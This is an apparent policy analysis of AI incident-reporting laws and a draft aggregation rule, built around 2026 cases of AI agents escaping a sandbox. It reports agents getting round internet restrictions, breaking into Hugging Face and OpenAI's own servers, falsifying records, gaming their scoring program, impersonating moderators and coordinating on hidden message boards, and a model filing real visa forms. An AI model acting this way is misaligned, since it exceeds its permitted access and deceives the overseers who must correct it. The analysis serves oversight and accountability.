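The second of these, when the deadline starts to run, may matter more. In California the 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it decides that an event qualifies. OpenAI historically treated misalignment as a research question, so it might never have made that decision. In New York the 72 hours also start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has yet classified the event.

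New York's office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, including for information gathered after an incident. California has less room to adapt. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but the definition that mattered in July, "critical safety incident", is not among those it is required to review.

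### The EU's deadlines and the research exclusion

The AI Act itself sets no reporting deadline in days for general-purpose models. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay by harmoniousdiscourse on the July incidents, cites deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, but these come from the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for general-purpose models and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger them.

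Some lawyers argue that none of these reporting requirements apply to testing inside a company. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test.

This argument has some force for OpenAI's internal model, which the company had not released. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had meant to isolate this test, even though the agents reached the real world.

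The argument fails for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, because the exclusion covers only work done before release and OpenAI had already released that model. A provider can't claim the exclusion for every later test of a product already in use.

The Act also offers some support for covering development. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so this doesn't settle the matter. The lawyers' reading would also have the odd result that regulators hear least about the tests developers often run on their newest models with safety filters switched off.

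### Three events under the three laws

The table below applies the rules to three of OpenAI's incidents. The dates for the Hugging Face attack count from 20 July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. The dates for OpenAI's own infrastructure count from the alert of 19 July. New York's law was not yet in force, so its column is hypothetical.

| Event | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
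| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable, as deception; due 4 August | Arguable; due 23 July | Probably, under the Code; due 25 July |
| Posts on the German wiki | No | No | Probably not, but OpenAI reported them |
| Compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Arguable, as deception; due 3 August | Arguable; due 22 July | Only if the research exclusion does not apply; due 24 July under the Code |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the first event, the Hugging Face attack, "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That is clearly right for the three triggers that require harm, because nobody was killed or hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion.

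It is less clear whether the deception trigger applies. The agents got round OpenAI's attempt to cut them off from the internet. Harmoniousdiscourse argues that they evaded no live safeguard because OpenAI had switched off the relevant controls, but although OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking, it had left the internet restrictions in place. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym is designed to elicit attacks on its own software targets, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

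The best evidence of deception came in mid-August, after Snow spoke, when the METR and Redwood team found that agents had falsified some of their own records. If OpenAI first learned of this then, the 15-day reporting period would have expired around the end of August.

This may not have been enough, because the falsified records the team found were small tests and the agents seem to have focused mostly on the program that scored their work. Someone would also have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the deception accompanied an autonomous cyberattack, which the statute lists as a route to catastrophe, so a cautious developer would have filed a report. Filing is confidential, and the law lets a developer amend its report later.

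harmoniousdiscourse thinks the attack would probably not have qualified in the EU, because it harmed nobody's health, breached no fundamental rights and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. The Act also covers serious harm to property, which harmoniousdiscourse leaves out, but that category is doubtful too, because Hugging Face found that the agents had only simulated their destructive operations. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better. Agents gained administrator-level control over several of another company's server clusters, which seems to be the kind of incident the category is meant for.

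The wiki posts are the easiest of the three to classify. By impersonating the site's moderators, the agents deceived a volunteer website rather than OpenAI, and they posed no obvious risk of catastrophe. The posts don't fit any of the EU's categories either. OpenAI still reported them to the Commission, either voluntarily or because its lawyers read the duty more broadly than outside commentators do. If OpenAI had to report them, and the OpenAI-linked visitors to the wiki in late June were staff who recognised the posts, then even the Code's longest deadline of 15 days would have passed around 11 July.

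The compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure comes closest to the wording of SB 53's deception trigger, because the agents were acting against their developer's systems. But SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so it's unclear whether using stolen credentials counts. The case for applying the EU's research exclusion is strongest for this incident, because the models known to be involved were internal.

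### Whether any law required disclosure

At the time, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Harmoniousdiscourse went further and claimed that no law had required OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose anything.

According to the essay, laws unrelated to AI might require the victim of a break-in to report it, but not the company whose agents broke in. US securities rules require public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but every company involved was private. Data breach laws cover whoever holds the personal data, so they would have applied to Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. The US duty to report attacks on critical infrastructure covers designated operators, which do not include AI developers.

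The essay describes this gap well, but the same laws could apply in other cases. A data breach law might well cover the leak of ChatGPT users' images, for example, because OpenAI itself held them. The securities rules will also start to matter if developers list their shares, as Anthropic plans to.

However, the essay overstates its case on the AI laws. SB 53's deception trigger contains a limited exemption for incidents during safety evaluations, but the essay says the law has none. The EU's duty to report incidents with general-purpose models had already applied for a year by 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies. The essay treats that date, which fell after the attack, as the start of the EU's rules for these models. In July OpenAI therefore had at least an arguable duty to tell the AI Office about the attack, and it had committed under the Code to do so within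 five days.

The claim is true if "disclosure" means telling the public. Any report OpenAI had to make would have gone to an authority, and in California it would have stayed confidential. No law in the first table requires a developer to publish an account of an incident or to tell the organisation its agents broke into.

State authorities can also subpoena information later, but they must first know that something happened. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. Bonta sued in November. According to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, which is a different charge from failing to report it.

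In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the change of position to the Hugging Face attack. Discussing how the gap in SB 53 arose, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, complained that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

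### Federal bills and the White House demand

No federal law yet requires AI developers to report incidents as such. Two bills in the House of Representatives would change that.

The first is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026, a day before agents took over OpenAI's package server. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would decide which models are covered and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee chairs.

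Unlike SB 53, Moran's bill would require developers to report a dangerous capability even if the model had not yet used it. The scope of this requirement would depend on thresholds that the Commerce Department would set after consulting developers and others, so developers would have a say in what they must report.

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill for models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, with a Commerce Department official in charge. Developers would have to report safety incidents. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, whereas under a purely federal system a state might learn of an incident only if Washington passed it on. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside auditors.

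OpenAI announced in mid-September that it supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its proposed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was still before Congress at the time.

The White House has moved faster, but with less legal force. In October its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The demand is not a legal duty, because no statute sets a trigger, deadline or penalty for it, but companies that want federal contracts or goodwill may treat it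 as one.

The day after that appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance separately defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

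The Hugging Face attack, the wiki posts and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure would probably all count under this definition. Its weak point is that it exempts actions directed by an adversarial source, such as a web page containing hidden malicious instructions. Many of OpenAI's agents followed instructions that other agents had left on a message board. A company that wanted to avoid reporting might call those instructions adversarial, even though its own models wrote them.

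| Measure | Status | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, introduced 25 June 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | No |
| White House demand for immediate disclosure | Statement by a task force, October 2026 | No |
| Agencies' guidance on control incidents | Voluntary practices, October 2026 | No |

### Medicare and the visa forms

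Two incidents that directly affected governments show how disclosure works without a clear duty to report. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In mid-August, OpenAI's review found unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and the government learned of the Medicare breach in September.

In the other case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government and made it public in October.

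Anthropic's report looks like the better example, but the difference in timing is smaller than it seems. Its model filed the first applications in May, about five months before the public heard of them. Anthropic did well to take the matter to the government whose website its model had used. In Australia, OpenAI's most avoidable delay came between mid-August and September, when it already knew that its agents had accessed government sites.

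Deadlines would have helped with that part of the delay. If OpenAI recognised the Medicare breach in mid-August, a 15-day rule would have required a report by about the end of the month, and New York's 72-hour rule would have required one within days. Neither would have shortened the two months before anyone noticed the breach. Detection was also slow in another Anthropic incident. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. They complained of a delay of about two months, almost all of which came before detection.

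A stricter deadline also helps only if the report reaches the people who need it. California's office may pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies. The statute doesn't mention foreign governments, so even a timely report might not have reached Australia. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly would have worked better in both cases, and would also have covered the volunteer cleaning up the German wiki.

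### How broad the trigger should be

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the triggers for mandatory reporting should be narrow. It accepts that near misses and other early warnings can matter for safety, but thinks companies should share them voluntarily. It argues that broad triggers would produce so many reports that officials might miss the serious ones, and that vague triggers would lead each company to report different things. It also argues that companies would share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange could create a legal duty to report.

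That last concern is plausible, because a company's lawyers will be wary of any meeting where an engineer's remark might start a 72-hour deadline. The Forum has some experience with information sharing, since its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including the ability of models to act autonomously. It describes the first year's results as promising. But its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have a direct interest in narrow reporting triggers.

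The Forum published its argument on 12 May 2026, the same day that an agent left the first post on OpenAI's message board. The post was the kind of early warning that the Forum wants companies to share voluntarily. However, OpenAI's leaders for detection and response still didn't know about the board in early July, and a company can't share a warning if its staff don't recognise it. A legal duty to report would have given the team that saw the board in May a reason to tell someone.

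The reply to the Forum is that triggers based on harm almost inevitably miss warning signs. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but most of the triggers it adopted apply only after someone has been killed or injured. The state's first annual summary, due in January 2027, could omit the Hugging Face attack. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Hoefer cites a recommendation by GovAI, a think tank, to extend reporting to near misses.

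An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act had a broader trigger. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" that no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have met that test. The message boards might have, depending on what counts as demonstrable evidence. The Forum's concern about vague wording is justified here, because two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same board.

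A better solution is a list of specific events that developers must report whether or not they cause harm. As harmoniousdiscourse notes, US aviation rules already require immediate notice of accidents and of a defined list of serious incidents, and voluntary reports supplement these mandatory ones. For AI agents, the list could start with unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, administrator control over the developer's own infrastructure, and falsified logs.

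The available figures suggest that officials could handle the reports such a list would produce. Anthropic's wider search found four incidents of unauthorised access. OpenAI would have filed more, since it has notified over 100 organisations, but a small office could read that many reports. A duty to report every suspicious episode would be much harder to manage, since companies and researchers were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of them. The number of reports depends much more on how precisely the law defines an event than on whether it requires harm.

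The list would cover the message boards only if it also included agents communicating through a channel that nobody approved. OpenAI staff noticed such communication on the package server in late May and again on 27 June, so the rule would have produced two reports about that server before the attack on Hugging Face.

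## Reporting several linked incidents together

Even a precise list of reportable events can miss a series of small ones. Suppose a developer has to file a report once its agents have broken into twelve organisations in a single incident. If they break into four organisations in each of three incidents, the developer doesn't have to report any of them. The developer also decides, at least at first, where one incident ends and the next begins, so it can stay below the threshold by counting one incident as several.

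An aggregation rule counts several linked incidents as one reportable incident when each is too small to report alone. Such rules exist for banks and cloud companies but not yet for AI developers.

Without an aggregation rule, a company can decline to report an incident because it resembles earlier ones, as OpenAI did with the wiki posts. Under such a rule, that resemblance would have counted in favour of reporting them.

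### How other laws count recurring incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, requires financial firms to report major IT incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) explains which incidents are major and when smaller ones add up. Recurring incidents count as one major incident if they:

- happened at least twice within six months
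- have the same apparent root cause
- together meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such incidents every month, though the smallest are exempt. The reasoning is that repeated small failures with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

To be major, an incident must affect critical services and, in most cases, pass two further thresholds, such as affecting more than 10% of the clients who use a service (or more than 100,000 of them) or lasting longer than 24 hours. Two outages that each hit 6% of a bank's clients could pass the client threshold together. That may depend on whether a client hit by both outages counts once or twice, which the article on recurring incidents doesn't specify.

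The aggregation rule is for incidents that would not count as major on their own. A bank doesn't need to add up malicious break-ins to critical systems, because every one is meant to count as major.

The EU has a similar rule under NIS2, its general cybersecurity directive. It covers cloud providers, data centres, search engines and social networks, among others, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, gives the same six-month window and the same test of apparent root cause. But the incidents must together meet the financial loss criterion. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* gives the threshold as €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

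Only losses to the company itself count. Under the same rule, an AI developer might not have to report a series of break-ins by its agents, even if they cost the victims a great deal of money.

The US covers linked incidents through its definition of a cybersecurity incident. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose cybersecurity incidents that were small individually but material (important to investors) when taken together. Many companies objected that they had too many incidents to track, and even a supporter warned of "overreporting to the point that it is meaningless for shareholders". The SEC dropped this separate duty in 2023 but kept a broad definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by splitting up related events.

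This prevents the crudest splitting, but a company that never compares its incidents may not notice that they form a series. DORA requires firms to check for such series every month. Later SEC guidance, as summarized on JD Supra, goes part of the way by advising companies to consider whether immaterial incidents were related and, if so, whether they were material together.

| Rule | Period | Link between incidents | What they must reach together | Regular check |
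|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Six months | Same apparent root cause | The criteria for a major incident | Monthly |
| NIS2 regulation | Six months | Same apparent root cause | The financial-loss threshold | None in the article |
| SEC definition | No fixed period | "Related" | Materiality to investors | None |

The SEC's definition would fit AI developers poorly even if they were publicly listed. Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, an occurrence counts only if it endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. The definition would cover the takeover of OpenAI's package server but not the damage to Hugging Face.

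### What the AI laws lack

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice all lack a rule for aggregating linked incidents. The two state laws come close to excluding aggregation for the largest harms, because they define catastrophic risk only by the harm from a single incident.

The trigger for deception leaves slightly more room for treating linked incidents together, because in both states it depends on whether a model's behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Ten small deceptions might show this when one does not. But a developer could reply that the law refers to an incident and that none of the ten met the test on its own.

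Aggregating the wiki posts would not have brought them within the Code either. They fit none of its categories, so a rule that adds incidents together would have had nothing to count, however many posts there were.

New York could probably fix this most easily, because its new office can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer must report when its agents have affected 12 outside organisations within six months. Four incidents share a root cause.

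| Date | Organisations affected | Total over the previous six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 3 | 3 |
| 10 May | 5 | 8 |
| 20 July | 2 | 10 |
| 25 August | 4 | 14 |

No incident is reportable alone, but together they pass the trigger on 25 August. If the last one happens on 15 September instead, the March incident is more than six months old and no longer counts. The total is then 11 organisations, so the developer has nothing to report, even though its agents have affected the same 14.

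Any fixed window has this problem. Companies that commented on the SEC's proposal suggested looking back one or two years, and either would catch both versions of the example. A longer window means keeping and comparing more records, which those companies disliked. AI developers mostly have the transcripts already, so their extra work would be sorting them.

A developer has some choice over how to date an incident. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, put its start anywhere from 7 to 11 July. DORA's method for measuring an incident's duration would help. Firms count from when the incident began or, if they don't know that, from when they detected it. If they later learn that it began earlier, they count from the first trace in the logs.

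A look-back review may find a missed incident that brings an earlier six-month total up to the reporting threshold. In the version that ends on 15 September with a total of 11, the developer might discover in December a missed incident from April that affected one more organisation. The total for the six months to 15 September would then be 12. But if the rule covers only the six months before the discovery, the developer counts just the July and September incidents, gets six and reports nothing. The rule should therefore apply to any six-month period, however long ago it was.

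### Who decides on the root cause

In the August version of the example, the developer could avoid reporting by deciding that the March, May or August incident had a different cause. Removing the March incident leaves 11 organisations, removing the May one leaves 9, and removing the August one leaves 10. If the developer removed only the July incident, it would still have to report, because the other three add up to 12.

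The developer will usually be the first to decide whether incidents belong together, since it has the evidence. It can describe the cause broadly or narrowly. Nearly all of OpenAI's incidents belong together if the cause was misalignment, but few do if it was a flaw in one package server. A company that wants to stay below a trigger will prefer the narrow description.

The word "apparent" in the EU rules limits this a little, because it lets a firm link incidents on a first impression. Commenters on the SEC's proposal suggested more concrete tests, such as whether the incidents involved the same attacker, vulnerability, systems or controls. "The same attacker" works for human hackers but is unclear for AI agents, because it could mean the same copy, the same model or the same developer. Failed controls are a better basis for linking incidents, because investigators can often tell which restriction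 an agent got past long before they know why it tried.

The authority should also be able to link incidents itself. A company that disagrees can explain why in its report, but should not be able to delay the report until the argument is over.

### When the deadline starts

The four incidents in the example pass the trigger on 25 August, possibly before anyone at the company knows it. The reporting period could start on that day, on the day somebody adds up the figures, or on the day the company accepts that the causes match. Under NIS2, according to a recital in Springlex (2024), deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of the significant incident. A company that takes until November to agree on a root cause could argue that it became aware only then.

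A monthly check would limit this delay. If the developer reviews its incidents on 31 August and has 15 days to report, the report is due on 15 September. If it instead reviews them quarterly, at the end of September, and investigates slowly, the report could easily be delayed until November.

The SEC does not let a company wait for full information once the company knows enough to judge whether an incident is material. It counts postponing a committee meeting past its normal date as unreasonable delay, as well as changing internal procedures to slow the decision, for example by extending the time allowed for assessing severity. An AI rule should do the same, because a developer in the middle of a crisis may well be rewriting its definitions of an incident.

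### When bundling hides a serious event

A developer can also hide a serious incident by combining it with minor ones. It might report in a quarterly summary that its agents had used exposed passwords at 14 organisations. If the agents did no more than try to log in at 13 of them but took over servers at the fourteenth, the summary would be true, but readers couldn't tell that one incident was much more serious than the rest.

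OpenAI's reply to Congress came close to this with its vague footnote about May and June. The larger totals have the same weakness. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company's notices concerned "misaligned agent activity", which covers both a break-in and an unwanted web post.

Under European guidance on data breaches, a company must report each notifiable breach separately, normally within 72 hours. To reduce paperwork, it may cover several breaches in one notice if they involved the same type of personal data, breached in the same way, over a fairly short time. The combined notice may arrive after 72 hours if the company explains why. A company could therefore delay reporting a serious breach while it counts minor ones.

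Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms report recurring incidents together only if none was major on its own, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2025). They report each major incident separately.

AI developers could keep a single file for linked incidents, with a separate entry for each. Each entry would give the date of the event, the date of discovery, the systems and organisations affected, and a severity rating. The file would also list the links between entries and the evidence for each link. An authority could then see both how the incidents are connected and how severe the worst one was.

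OpenAI's disclosure of 16 October has some of these features. Forlini reports that the incidents involved financial, medical and government data. The disclosure also distinguished the two critical incidents from the rest, which a single total would not have done.

The developer should update the file as it finds new links, and be free to remove a link that turns out to be wrong. Under European data breach guidance, a company faces no penalty for reporting a breach that later proves not to have been one. Developers should likewise face no penalty for linking incidents early if the link proves wrong.

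### A draft rule for AI developers

The following rule borrows the window and monthly check from DORA, and the five-day deadline from the Code of Practice.

1. The developer logs every event in which an agent got past a restriction, used a password or channel without permission, or affected an outside organisation. This applies whichever department handles the event.
2. Incidents are linked if one made another possible, if the same control failed, or if agents did much the same forbidden thing in each. A provisional judgement is enough.
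3. Linked incidents count as one reportable incident if they affected at least 12 outside organisations within any six months. They also count as one if the behaviour happened again within six months of staff first noticing it, even if nobody was harmed.
4. Incidents that affected at least 30 outside organisations within any six months count together whatever their causes.
5. The developer reports within five days of having good reason to see the link, and at the latest within five days of its next monthly review.
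6. The report is a linked file with separate entries. An incident that is reportable alone keeps its own deadline. The authority may add or remove links.

### Testing the rule on OpenAI's incidents

The trigger of 12 organisations would not have been met before the attack on Hugging Face. The message boards were on OpenAI's own server, and the wiki was one small website. OpenAI did not discover its agents' access to Australian government sites until mid-August.

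The recurrence trigger works much better. OpenAI staff noticed message boards on the package server around 26 May and again on 27 June. Under this trigger, the report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before agents broke into Hugging Face. With California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in.

If the responders did not know about the May board, a review on 30 June should have connected the two sightings. The report would then have been due on 5 July, still two days before cyber evaluations resumed.

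| Event | Effect of the draft rule |
|---|---|
| Message board noticed in late May | Entry in the log, no report |
| Wiki posts, if staff recognised them in late June | Recurrence of unapproved communication; report due by 1 July if staff saw the link on 26 June |
| Message board seen on 27 June | Recurrence on the same server; report due by 2 July |
| New message board and internet access on 8 July | Update to the existing file |
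| Attack on Hugging Face | Separate entry, with its own deadline where the law sets one |
| Attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure | The same |

The wiki entry depends on the first clause of the rule. OpenAI treated the posts as a research matter, so a rule that applied only to the security team's records would not have covered the wiki.

A report on 2 July might not have prevented the attack, since a government office could hardly have assessed it and intervened within nine days. Preparing the report would probably have mattered more, because someone at OpenAI would have had to put the May and June sightings side by side and show them to the security leaders, who did not know about the board.

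The 12-organisation trigger is also easy to avoid after the attack. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, but it has not published a date and cause for each case. If 100 organisations were divided equally among ten causes, each cause would account for only 10, and none would reach the trigger. The draft therefore has a higher trigger that applies regardless of cause. If all of this activity took place within one year, at least 50 of the organisations must fall within one half of that year. OpenAI sends notices when in doubt, but even if 40% of them were precautionary, one half-year would still reach 30.

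The strongest objection to the draft is that OpenAI runs so many agents that some forbidden behaviour will recur all the time, so the recurrence trigger would be met almost permanently. This is less of a burden than it sounds, because later incidents are added to an existing file and don't each need a new report. It would still be worth testing the rule on a few months of real logs before making it law, especially to see how many trivial events the third linking test brings in, since an agent that skips a minor instruction twice should not trigger a report to the government.

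Keeping the log would also cost money, but so does a look-back review, and OpenAI's review is expensive partly because nobody sorted these events as they happened.

The rule still has a gap when the incidents happen at different companies. If the four incidents in the worked example took place at four developers that used the same contractor, no developer would reach 12, even though one faulty exercise had affected 14 organisations. Only the contractor or the authority could add the incidents together. European data breach guidance suggests that a company name its contractor in the notice if the contractor caused the breach, particularly when the contractor has other customers. AI developers should have to do the same in every entry, so that an authority can search its files by contractor.

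## Confidential reporting by staff and companies

An authority can search only the files that companies send it, and those files contain only what somebody recognised as an incident and wrote down. Confidential reporting lets staff get around this limit by telling a body outside their own management about problems they have noticed. That body knows who they are but protects their identity.

Confidential reporting is most useful for information that no reporting trigger covers. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May harmed nobody, and no law clearly required a report. A responder who found another board on 27 June might have suspected a connection without being able to show one. In August, anyone at OpenAI who knew about the German wiki could have told the METR and Redwood investigators that it existed, which they could not have learned from the data OpenAI gave them.

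Some OpenAI staff spoke out, but mostly to journalists and after the attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republishes a New York Times story, two employees emailed top executives months before the incidents, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The emails went only to people who had a reason to set them aside, since the executives told the two employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

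### Anonymous, confidential and other reports

Only the reporter knows who sent an anonymous report. This gives the best protection against retaliation, but the recipient usually can't ask questions. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that anonymity can make a follow-up investigation difficult or impossible. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and can contact them with questions.

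Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or a serious danger to someone who may be able to stop it. A whistleblower can be named, confidential or anonymous, and the law may forbid their employer to retaliate. A confidential safety report doesn't have to accuse anyone, and in aviation it is often about the reporter's own mistake.

Information sharing between companies is different again, because it is a continuing exchange in which each company expects to learn something from the others.

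### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known confidential reporting system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew, approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

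The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an organisation that did not regulate them, so it asked NASA to run the programme. The FAA helps to pay for it, but NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens to a report:

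1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anybody else sends NASA a form, on paper or online. A strip at the top gives their name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It passes crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA gets both, with the names left in.
3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
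4. The analysts combine reports about the same event into one record, and may phone a reporter to clear something up.
5. NASA returns the strip as proof that the person filed a report, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and later destroys the original.
6. Reports that the analysts chose for closer study go into a public database.

Reports are therefore confidential at first and anonymous later. Once NASA has returned the strip, it can't reveal who wrote the report because it no longer has a record of the person's identity.

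Reporters also get limited protection from penalties. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or accident, or shown the pilot to be unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

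The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The agency can still act if it learns of the violation from another source. Filing with NASA doesn't replace any report that other rules require.

### What the reports can and can't show

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts lead to small repairs. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, for example, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA can't order such changes and relies on others to make them.

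Nobody checks most of the reports, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that it does not verify them. The FAA points out that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and some reporters may also play down their own part in an event.

The reports can't show how often something happens either, because people choose whether to send them. Suppose 1,000 events occur in one year and people report 5% of them, which gives 50 reports. The next year, only 500 occur, but people report 12%, which gives 60. Reports rise by a fifth even though events halve. Actual reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying, but that drop alone doesn't show whether the remaining flights were safer. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends but thinks they can be very effective for spotting hazards.

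A confidential system for AI would have the same weakness, so it could guide a look-back review but not replace one.

### Design choices in nine industries

Wei and Heim studied how nine US industries handle incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They left out whistleblowing and outside attacks on AI systems, so their findings apply best to ordinary safety reports.

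They conclude that a single reporting system rarely both helps an industry learn and holds companies to account. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them. In most of these industries, regulators receive the mandatory reports, while systems run by agencies without regulatory powers tend not to punish people for what they report. On this reasoning, the state offices that receive mandatory AI reports should not also run a confidential reporting channel.

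A reporting system that covered only harmful events would miss many safety incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI agents, but OpenAI staff noticed the first message board about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

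It also helps to hear from several people about the same event. The FAA's systems capture an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Having several sources also helps investigators link incidents, since each witness may have seen only one. An analyst who received one report about the May board and another about the June board could have connected them even if neither witness had.

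The aviation model has failed at least once. NASA also runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### What exists for frontier AI

Staff and companies can already use several channels, though there is little public evidence of how well they work.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Evidence of use |
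|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel under SB 53, California | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, at the largest developers | Catastrophic danger; breaches of SB 53 | No public figures found |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors | Harmful practices and breaches of the AI Act | No public figures found |
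| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | The six member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | The Forum reports improvements but gives no examples |
| Private reports to METR | Developers | Agents acting against their users' intentions | METR used them in a public risk report |

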